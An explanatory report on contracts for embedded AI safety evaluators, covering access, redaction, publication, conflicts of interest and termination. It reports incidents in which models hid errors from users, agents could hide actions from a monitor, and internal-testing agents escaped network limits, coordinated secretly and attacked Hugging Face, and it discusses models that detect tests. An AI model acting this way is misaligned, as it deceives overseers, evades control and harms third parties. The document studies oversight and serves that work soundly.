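# Embedded Evaluators in Frontier AI Companies: Redaction, Publication and Reporting Terms in Their Contracts

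## What embedded evaluators are and what their contracts must settle

An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside an AI company, with access to models, records and people that the public does not see, to judge how safe the company's systems and practices are. The practice dates from 2026. In March, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, sent one person to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for three weeks. By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had agreed to host larger teams. The companies admit evaluators by agreement, so a private contract determines what they may read, whom they may question and how much of what they learn reaches anyone else.

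*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, describes the role in detail. Charnock and colleagues argue that an embedded evaluator should have about as much access as an employee who assesses the same risks, or as a senior researcher in alignment (making models do what their developers intend). The evaluator could in theory work remotely, but they prefer the company's offices, where evaluators pick up more context and the company can better protect sensitive systems.

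Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the job in similar terms: evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. OpenAI prefers the term "embedded assessor" and has applied it to narrower work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab will have access at OpenAI from December, but much less than an employee has. Readers therefore can't infer much about an evaluator's access from the label alone.

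### Testers, auditors and inspectors

In most outside testing of AI models, by contrast, the company lets a testing organisation try the model before release through an API, an internet connection that the tester's software uses to send prompts and collect replies. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June (METR 2026), is an example with relatively generous access. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" variant without the usual safety restraints, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Such access lets a tester learn a good deal about what a model can do, but METR relied on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire for information about how the company uses the model in-house.

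A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that somebody else wrote, and gives an opinion in a form that investors know how to read. Embedded evaluators have no such rules, and often have to work out the right question first. When Anthropic announced its first partner in September 2026, it conceded that there were no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying for them. An AI audit closer to the financial kind is coming in Illinois. Charnock and colleagues note that a law there, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to check their compliance with it.

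American law gives government inspectors the right to enter nuclear plants, banks and meatpacking plants, and the business neither picks the inspector nor negotiates what the inspector may read. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Like those examiners, METR's staff have a desk and a laptop inside the company, but they lack an examiner's authority, because Anthropic chose METR and negotiated the terms with it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes even its work with the American and British state institutes for AI testing as voluntary.

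### The things an evaluator examines

While training a large model, the company saves copies of it, called checkpoints. By asking a series of checkpoints the same questions, an evaluator can find out roughly when a behaviour first appeared, which cannot be learned from the finished model alone.

Training records include the data the model learned from. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. Records of this process also include the tasks, the scores and the transcripts of the attempts, which engineers call rollouts. They can contain unexpected behavior. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's published finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. A tester with access only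 to the released model would have had little chance of discovering this.

Monitoring logs come from software that reads what a company's AI agents do and flags suspicious actions for review. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. Evaluators want to know whether the monitor covers everything that matters and whether anybody acts on the flags. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system. They found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits had not verified the fixes.

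Embedded evaluators have their clearest advantage over ordinary testers in assessing internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model inside its own operations, often before public release. The risk depends on permissions, security controls and supervision habits that testers cannot see through an outside connection. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing bypassed restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Testing a finished product would not have covered the containment weaknesses that let them do this.

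### From informal pilots to the pledges of September 2026

As late as 2024, METR had no formal arrangement with any AI company. It had tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release but asked people not to call that work an audit. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and never had access to the final version of GPT-4 for testing.

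By November 2025 outside testing had become routine, but its terms were still strict. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms: independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and trials by subject experts. The contract extracts OpenAI published define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's work product and the terms of the agreement, and they require OpenAI's written approval before any publication. METR, Apollo Research and others did publish reports after such reviews, but a tester bound by those clauses could not freely describe even the conditions it had worked under.

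The 2026 pilots went further. From February to March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, to assess the risks of AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the results. During a three-week visit to Anthropic in March, METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the monitoring of internal agents. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

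On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. In it he committed Anthropic "unilaterally" to hosting embedded evaluators to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, though Nadella warned against leaving oversight to a few entities, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. More than 100 researchers responded with a letter asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent".

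On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first partner. Accenture already had a business group built around Claude. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord is voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes its clause on outsiders as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives OpenAI's version, in which the company agrees to independent assessments of its safety controls. Under either wording, a company could arguably comply by giving an ordinary tester API access,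 so the accord commits companies to less than Amodei and Altman had promised two weeks earlier.

### The engagements so far

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in mid-October Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four assessors. Transluce and METR are nonprofits. Apollo Research, which describes its part in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), specialises in scheming, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of how a model computes internally. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's terms at length in *OpenAI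 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A dash in the table marks an engagement for which the quoted passages give no duration.

| Company | Evaluator | Length and staff | Subject | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | From October 2026; six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | CNA |
| Anthropic | Faculty (Accenture) | At an early stage | Attempts to provoke misbehaviour, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | Anthropic |
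| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Four months; six people | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Apollo Research |
| OpenAI | METR | – | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | thezvi |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce |
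| OpenAI | Goodfire | – | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | thezvi |

Some of these are likely to grow. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a second, broader assessment of monitoring, though they haven't settled its scope, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire differs from the others because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. It will publish some of what it learns, but thezvi thinks the job looks a lot like contract work. Although Goodfire meets the definition of an embedded organisation, it probably won't do the same job for the public as METR or Apollo.

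Anthropic also counts SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, among its evaluators. SecureBio is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Its role is therefore closer to the older kind of outside review.

### What the public needs and what the company needs

A company that earns money from a model also decides whether the model is safe, and it holds nearly all the evidence. When the company reports that it found no problems, readers cannot tell whether it searched thoroughly. The pilots lend some support to this concern, since one visitor at Anthropic and two at OpenAI found flaws in monitoring systems within about three weeks. But outside findings persuade people only if the evaluator can publish unwelcome ones and tell readers what it could not check.

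The company has good reasons to keep some information confidential. Details of its training methods and computing power are very valuable to competitors, and an evaluator's employee may later work for one. A precise description of a weakness in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it. Customers have not agreed to have their data inspected. Charnock and colleagues also mention a less sympathetic concern, that evaluators will uncover improprieties and cause the company legal or reputational trouble. They propose giving the company a narrow right to redact sensitive information while the evaluator keeps control of the text, so that the company cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

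The two interests conflict when the confidential information is also the evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR set out to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help a rival do the same. But because of the redactions, readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

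### The decisions a contract must fix

The parties must first agree which organisation will do the evaluation, who will pay for it, and whether the company may reject individual evaluators. For instance, each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

An evaluation team may come before a release, after an incident, at regular intervals or permanently, and the contract should fix how long it stays. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site and got to six only because OpenAI invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If evaluators were present continuously, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, they would not depend on such invitations.

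Access terms cover which questions, models, records and dates are open to the evaluator, and who decides on unforeseen requests. Transluce may request more access as its work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

The parties then need rules for redaction, the removal of specific information from a report at the company's request. They must list the permissible grounds and settle whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing. In the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions, but in November METR could disclose them at Anthropic and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

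Even if the company redacts nothing, an evaluator may lack the right to publish its report, so the contract should cover publication separately from redaction. It should settle who holds editorial control, meaning the power to decide a report's methods, conclusions, wording and release. It should also settle how long the company has to read a draft and which results, if any, are excluded from publication. For example, Transluce has editorial control of its report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

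Finally, the reporting terms must settle who has to be told of a finding and how quickly, whether or not it is ever made public. The recipients could include a senior employee responsible for safety, a committee of the board and a government body. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An evaluator who discovers in the second week of a four-month stay that agents can switch off their own monitoring needs to know whom to tell that day.

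## Choosing, paying and replacing the evaluator

An evaluator that finds something alarming has reason to consider the consequences of reporting it. The company under examination usually chose the evaluator, sometimes pays it, can often reject members of its team, and decides whether to invite it back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" in which outside evaluators work without a uniform set of rules. This can affect a report even if nobody offers a bribe, because an evaluator that hopes to return next year can choose an easier question or milder wording without writing anything false. A contract can't remove that temptation, but it can limit the company's ability to penalize the evaluator.

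### Two published standards

The fullest public lists of such terms come from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of every kind, on 4 December 2025. Its open letter on embedded evaluators, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, followed on 18 September 2026. More than 200 people have signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed, so some signatories are asking for terms under which their own organisations would work.

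The letter sets five conditions:

- Companies should rely on evaluators that are meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. The evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations with relevant technical expertise, covering a range of priority risks. It should encourage them to tell readers where they disagree with one another or with the company's employees.
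- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies should narrow their non-disclosure agreements, allow prompt and unfiltered contact with the board, and permit publication of findings and evidence. They may redact only within a time limit, to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can trust to continue after bad news.
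- Access should match that of senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Companies may make exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

AEF-1 is more exact and less demanding. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist. METR filled in the checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce has promised to use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. Section 2.2 rules out "organizational or financial control" of the evaluator by the company whose system it evaluates. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation. Its more specific prompts cover equity stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator, and whether anyone on the evaluation team "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor.

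The documents differ mainly in how they treat a known conflict of interest. If an evaluator also sells consulting services to its host, but not enough to amount to financial control, section 2.4 of AEF-1 requires the evaluator to disclose the business to readers. Under the letter, the company should have chosen a different evaluator if the business is significant.

### Who pays, and what else they buy

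Accenture, Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, fails the letter's test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that the companies' joint business group dates from a partnership announced in December 2025. The direct funding is the smaller problem, since the letter forbids only pay that depends on findings. The larger problem is that Accenture has a business built around Claude. That business presumably does better when clients trust Claude, and a damaging report would hurt it whoever paid for the evaluation. However, Accenture is a very large firm with many other clients, and could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its access to a leading developer.

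Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for their pilot. Transluce says OpenAI covers the cost of compute, devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace. None of this is income for Transluce's staff, but a company that pays for compute can still slow an investigation by providing too little. The contract should therefore set the compute budget before testing starts and reserve some of it for following up unexpected findings. METR also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic is discussing pilots with other nonprofits that would bring their own funding.

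Those nonprofits still need funders. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, who says he used AI extensively to chart the connections, traced the funding and careers behind the Forum's members in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He describes a repeated pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluation groups, and staff move freely among all of them. The chief executive of one such group, Guidelight, was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, and a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would feel about evaluators of BP and Shell that had similar backers.

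He has a good case that readers should know about these ties. But he doesn't identify a finding that a donor changed, and he says his argument is about the structure, not anybody's conduct. The donors' interests may also conflict with each other. Much of this money came from people worried that AI could cause a catastrophe, and an evaluator who wanted to please them might exaggerate a danger instead of hiding it.

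People involved in the Forum responded to the essay by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) then argued that the standard is full of loopholes, one of which lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He is right that the checklist has no specific prompt for this, but the general rule in section 2.4 covers any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, and it's hard to see how an evaluator could honestly leave out a major donor with a fortune in the host's shares. However, the evaluator decides what counts as relevant. METR's conflict policy has a useful test, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published the full details. A contract could avoid most disputes about relevance by requiring the evaluator to list every donor who supplies more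 than, say, 5 percent of its budget, along with any known holdings in the host or its rivals.

### Ownership by a rival

Bak-Coleman also correctly points out that section 2.2 of AEF-1 covers only control by the company under evaluation. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic, and vice versa, without breaking that section. The prompt on equity stakes would disclose a rival's shareholding, but disclosure doesn't stop the rival from using its influence. The letter closes most of the gap by excluding ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, though it does not say whether a minority shareholding counts as ownership.

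In Goodfire's case, Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An offer of that size would be far larger than any evaluation fee.

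Goodfire's ties do limited damage in its present job, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who want to know what is wrong with their training runs and would gain little from flattery. The ties would matter much more if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work to the public as proof of safety. Bak-Coleman offers a medical precedent. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing product. The member may then join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could similarly keep anyone with a tie to a rival out of the final judgment. If the rival has invested in the evaluator itself, everyone there has the tie, so the contract should set a maximum stake and forbid acquisition talks until some months after the report.

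### What happened when Gujarat changed who chose the auditors

The best evidence that these arrangements change what auditors write comes from environmental audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat requires many of its more polluting plants to submit yearly audits, and the plants normally choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

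The researchers left about half the plants under the usual system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings sat just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The improvement held when researchers compared the same audit firms under both systems, so better firms alone cannot explain it. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with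 the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

Repeat checks would carry over best to AI. A second team could rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests on the same checkpoints, or read some of the same transcripts without knowing the first team's conclusions. The host would need to preserve the material and give the second team access, so the original contract has to provide for both. But the Gujarat engineers were checking a number, while an embedded evaluator's most important conclusion is often a judgment on which two competent teams could disagree in good faith, such as whether a company's monitoring would catch a determined agent. A repeat check also wouldn't reveal questions the first evaluator had avoided asking so as not to offend the host.

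Companies could pay fixed rates into a central pool, from which a body outside their control could pay the evaluators. This would help most with firms like Accenture that charge for the work, and less with METR or Transluce, which take no fee from their hosts but depend on them for access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, replacing the current reliance on vendors that companies select. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* bases its model on the TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began by inspecting steam boilers, and recommends building such institutions before the first disaster.

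Random assignment is the hardest part to copy. Gujarat had enough auditors doing roughly the same job to assign them by lot. OpenAI's four assessors have different specialities, so a random draw could send the interpretability laboratory to review test design. Yet letting the company choose its evaluator may do more harm in AI than it did in Gujarat. An environmental auditor who offended one plant's managers could look for work at hundreds of other plants, whereas an AI evaluator who offends OpenAI loses one of perhaps half a dozen possible hosts. As a compromise, an outside body could draw up a shortlist of qualified evaluators for each assignment and let the company strike out one name, with reasons.

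Gujarat's regulator could require audits, whereas AI companies host evaluators voluntarily and could leave a similar scheme if they disliked it. The Gujarat experiment also introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so its results cannot show which change mattered most, or whether a payment pool would work alone.

### Approving staff, past jobs and job offers

Mother Jones treats OpenAI's power to approve individual researchers, such as Transluce's, as a sign that the assessments aren't truly independent. Some screening is reasonable, because the researchers will see material that rivals and hackers want. But a veto also makes it easy to exclude a known critic. OpenAI has good reason to check candidates for ties to rivals but little reason to object to one who is too friendly to OpenAI, which is the conflict of interest that readers worry about most.

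The contract can keep the screening while limiting its abuse. The company should have to give a written reason for each rejection within about a week, chosen from a short list of grounds that excludes a person's published opinions. The evaluator, not the company, should name the replacement, and it should be free to publish the number of rejections and the ground for each without naming anybody. The evaluator has to check for itself whether a person has ties that would make them too friendly to the company.

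Bak-Coleman's strongest criticism of AEF-1 concerns these personal ties. Because the standard asks only whether staff work for the company "simultaneously", someone who left the company last month, finished a consulting job there, or has a job offer from it in hand can truthfully answer no. He contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months, and gives three examples:

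- While METR was assessing AI research at Anthropic for its report of November 2026, one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- A co-author of Transluce's report on mental health, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI and appears among the contributors to the company's own GPT-4o safety document.
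- METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered OpenAI and credits a researcher who had recently left the company, but its AEF-1 checklist does not mention his previous job.

The job talks support his criticism of the checklist, but they are evidence against concealment because he found them in METR's own published disclosures. METR evidently thought readers should know about them, even though the specific question did not require it to disclose them. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, the checklist omitted a recent job despite the general duty to disclose conflicts. An evaluator under pressure will probably answer only the specific questions, so the question should cover employment, consulting, equity and job discussions over the previous four years.

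Family and friends raise a similar problem. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister before assessing it. No specific prompt in the checklist would catch this, though the general rule should if the evaluator is honest. Contracts can't list every relationship, but they could at least cover parents and siblings, and any gift or sale of shares in the host during the year before the engagement.

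Disclosure is too weak a remedy when an evaluator may be offered a job at the host. The chance of a much larger salary gives the evaluator a stake in the report, and disclosing that stake doesn't remove it. Requiring evaluators to step aside is more practical than banning later employment, because California, where both Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, voids most agreements that restrict where people may work. A ban would also discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators, since so many of the jobs in their field are at AI companies. Anyone who starts talking to the host about a job should report it the same day and stop working on the assessment, and the host should agree not to recruit from the team until the report is out. Lawyers would need to check even that promise against competition law.

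OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, which OpenAI says it developed with input from the assessors. During a cooling-off period, which follows an engagement, evaluator staff may not take certain work, such as embedding at a rival. This rule mainly protects the host, because staff could otherwise take its secrets to a competitor. Readers benefit only if the rule also covers jobs and consulting at the host.

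Few organisations do this work, and a long cooling-off period would reduce how much of it they can do. If each of Apollo Research's six people at OpenAI had to wait six months before embedding elsewhere, Apollo would lose more working time to the wait than it spent on the four-month assessment. A ban on simultaneous work would do even more damage if it applied to whole organisations. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and comparing the two companies is among the most useful things it could do for the public. Contracts should apply both restrictions to individuals and let the organisation serve rival companies with separate teams that do not share confidential material.

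### The hope of being invited back

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with future access, which a company can use to influence a current evaluation. This is largely true. An evaluator can disclose a planned follow-up engagement, as Transluce did, but no checklist can measure how badly it wants the engagement to go ahead. Transluce and METR both have unsettled follow-up work at OpenAI, so both could still lose that work while they are writing their first reports.

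Apollo has shown that an evaluator can still complain. About three weeks after announcing its pilot, it was publicly criticising OpenAI's limits as too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Saying so took some courage, especially since Apollo has often done joint research with OpenAI. But Apollo was objecting to its terms, which it had the right to discuss, and had not yet reported a damaging finding about a model. News coverage would also not show evaluators who decided to keep quiet.

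The parties can weaken this incentive by agreeing on renewal before the results are known. One contract could cover two or three engagements on fixed dates, or the company could have to decide on renewal before it receives the draft report. If the company later cancels, everybody can see whether it did so after receiving the results.

### Ending the contract early

The most direct way for a company to pressure an evaluator is to end its contract. Transluce's published terms let it take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may also approach the committee directly. The terms do not cover what happens to its work if OpenAI ends the pilot early. Embedded evaluators often work on company laptops inside company systems, so a company that cancels their accounts may also cut them off from their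 own notes. OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report has increased concern about this kind of pressure.

AI companies that replace their evaluator should face a disclosure rule like the one for American listed companies that dismiss their auditor. A listed company must announce the dismissal publicly on Form 8-K within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts. The auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's version, and the company must file that letter too. A similar rule would make it harder for an AI company to replace a difficult evaluator with an easier one and present the change as routine. The new evaluator should also be able to read its predecessor's complete findings and speak to the predecessor's staff.

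A termination clause along these lines would let the evaluator publish completed work:

> 1. Either party may end this engagement by giving 30 days' written notice with reasons. The Company may suspend access immediately only to stop a specific security or legal breach, which it must describe to the Evaluator in writing within two working days.
> 2. The Company may not end, suspend or shorten the engagement because of the Evaluator's reasonable methods, findings or conclusions.
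> 3. The Evaluator may publish a report on all work completed before its access ended. Completed work means any test, interview or review of records that has produced a result, even if other planned work remains unfinished.
> 4. For 30 days after access ends, the Company will give the Evaluator supervised access to its notes, results and supporting records to write the report. The Company will preserve these records for 12 months.
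> 5. The redaction rules and review period in this contract continue to apply. Termination gives the Company no new grounds for redaction and no extra time for review.
> 6. The Evaluator may state publicly, without the Company's approval, when the engagement ended, who ended it, what reasons that party gave, and which planned work remains undone.
> 7. The Company will pay the fees and costs agreed for the full term, unless the Evaluator ended the engagement or committed a serious breach. The Company will not demand repayment, or sue the Evaluator or its staff for publishing as this contract allows.
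> 8. Paragraphs 3 to 7 remain in force after the engagement ends.

Unfinished work can mislead, because an evaluator who has read a third of the transcripts may have found the worst ones first, or the mildest. Paragraph 6 partly addresses this by letting the evaluator explain what it had left to do, and the company can always publish a reply. Even an evaluator that leaked the company's secrets should keep its right to publish. If an alleged breach cancelled that right, a company facing a bad report would have a strong reason to allege one. The company could still sue over a leak, and the redaction rules would still protect its remaining secrets.

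The clause preserves only the publication rights the evaluator already had, so Transluce still could not publish its results about OpenAI's internal-only models.

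## When the evaluator arrives and what it may see

An evaluator's start date limits what it can discover, because AI companies do not keep every record and their employees forget why they made particular decisions. Under the contract, the evaluator could start work before or during a training run, before the company first uses the model internally, or after an incident. The contract can include several of these triggers and should define each by an event that both sides can date.

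### Four possible starting points

An evaluator that arrives before training can influence what the company records. A large run produces more data than anyone wants to store, so engineers decide in advance how often to save a checkpoint and which transcripts to keep. An evaluator that arrives later can't examine what they discarded. The early evaluator can also ask the company to write down which behaviour would make it stop the run. If the company waits until it has the results to decide this, it will find it easier to judge a worrying result acceptable.

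Evaluators who start during the training run depend on whatever the company saved before they arrived, but they can watch problems develop and question engineers about that week's decisions. OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, which thezvi quotes, include records of training interventions, the changes engineers make to steer a run. Apollo needs these records because one claim it is testing is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls. Testing only the finished model cannot show whether this is true, because if engineers saw bad behaviour halfway through and penalised it, the model may have stopped behaving badly or learned to hide it, and a tester could see the same good behaviour in both cases.

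An evaluator that arrives after training, just before internal deployment, may have only the final checkpoint to test. Apollo Research (2026) warns about relying on such tests. Some models can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave more safely during the test. A model with this ability that was also capable of deception could look harmless in testing and then act differently in use. By the final checkpoint, the model may already have learned to recognise tests, while an earlier checkpoint might show the same bad tendency more openly.

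Apollo Research proposes that outsiders assess the training run itself. It concedes that developers know far more about their own runs than an outsider could learn. However, detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and a specialist group can apply those skills at several developers. The group can also read sensitive internal material and report only its conclusion, which gives the developer's claims some credibility without exposing the developer's methods. Specialists can share their expertise across developers only if such assessments become normal practice, rather than a one-off favour from a cooperative company.

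A big advantage of arriving just before internal deployment is that the evaluator's findings can still affect the model's permissions, because the company has not yet given the model access to its systems. But the contract has to define this trigger carefully. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit weaknesses in software. A contract tied to public releases would not have covered this model. One tied to "internal deployment" might have missed it too, because a company could argue that testing a model isn't deploying it. A safer trigger is the first time a model can use tools on the company's systems, whatever the purpose.

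One visit before deployment also won't cover later changes. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when the model exceeds the previous best results during training, or when its developer adds a tool such as web search. Both events would work as triggers for a return visit because the company learns of them immediately. A fixed schedule is simpler. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report* in late 2026.

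### How the Hugging Face investigation unfolded

An evaluator that arrives after an incident knows what to look for but has to work with the records that survived. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI is the best-documented example. The dates below come from METR, except the 21 July date for OpenAI's disclosure, which comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

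| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–8 July | OpenAI starts the ExploitGym runs. Agents that should be isolated discover that they can exchange messages through Artifactory, a store of software packages, and set up a message board there. |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join an attack on Hugging Face and run their own code on its servers. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 20 July | OpenAI copies the contents of the message board. |
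| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models carried out the attack. |
| 29–31 July | OpenAI agrees to an investigation of seven questions. The investigators arrive the same evening and start with about 80 transcripts. They receive about 200 more, and the full copy of the board's messages late on the last day. |
| 3 August | The investigators propose a broader set of data. OpenAI chooses to continue with the existing set because a fuller one would take too long. |
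| 5–6 August | Second visit, using the same transcripts. |
| 7 August | The investigators' second draft warns that they may be missing important events. |
| 12 August | OpenAI sends feedback, confirms that the transcripts cover only part of the activity, and invites the investigators back. |
| 15–16 August | Third visit. OpenAI supplies 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, for a total of about 1,300. |
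| 26 August | METR publishes the report. |

The investigators arrived 18 days after the attack began, and by then some of the evidence was missing or doubtful. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from testing whether the model would do the same thing again in a similar situation. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. Resets of the agents' working environments had wiped parts of the record. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights that probably would have let them edit it. METR thinks they are unlikely to have done so but couldn't rule it out.

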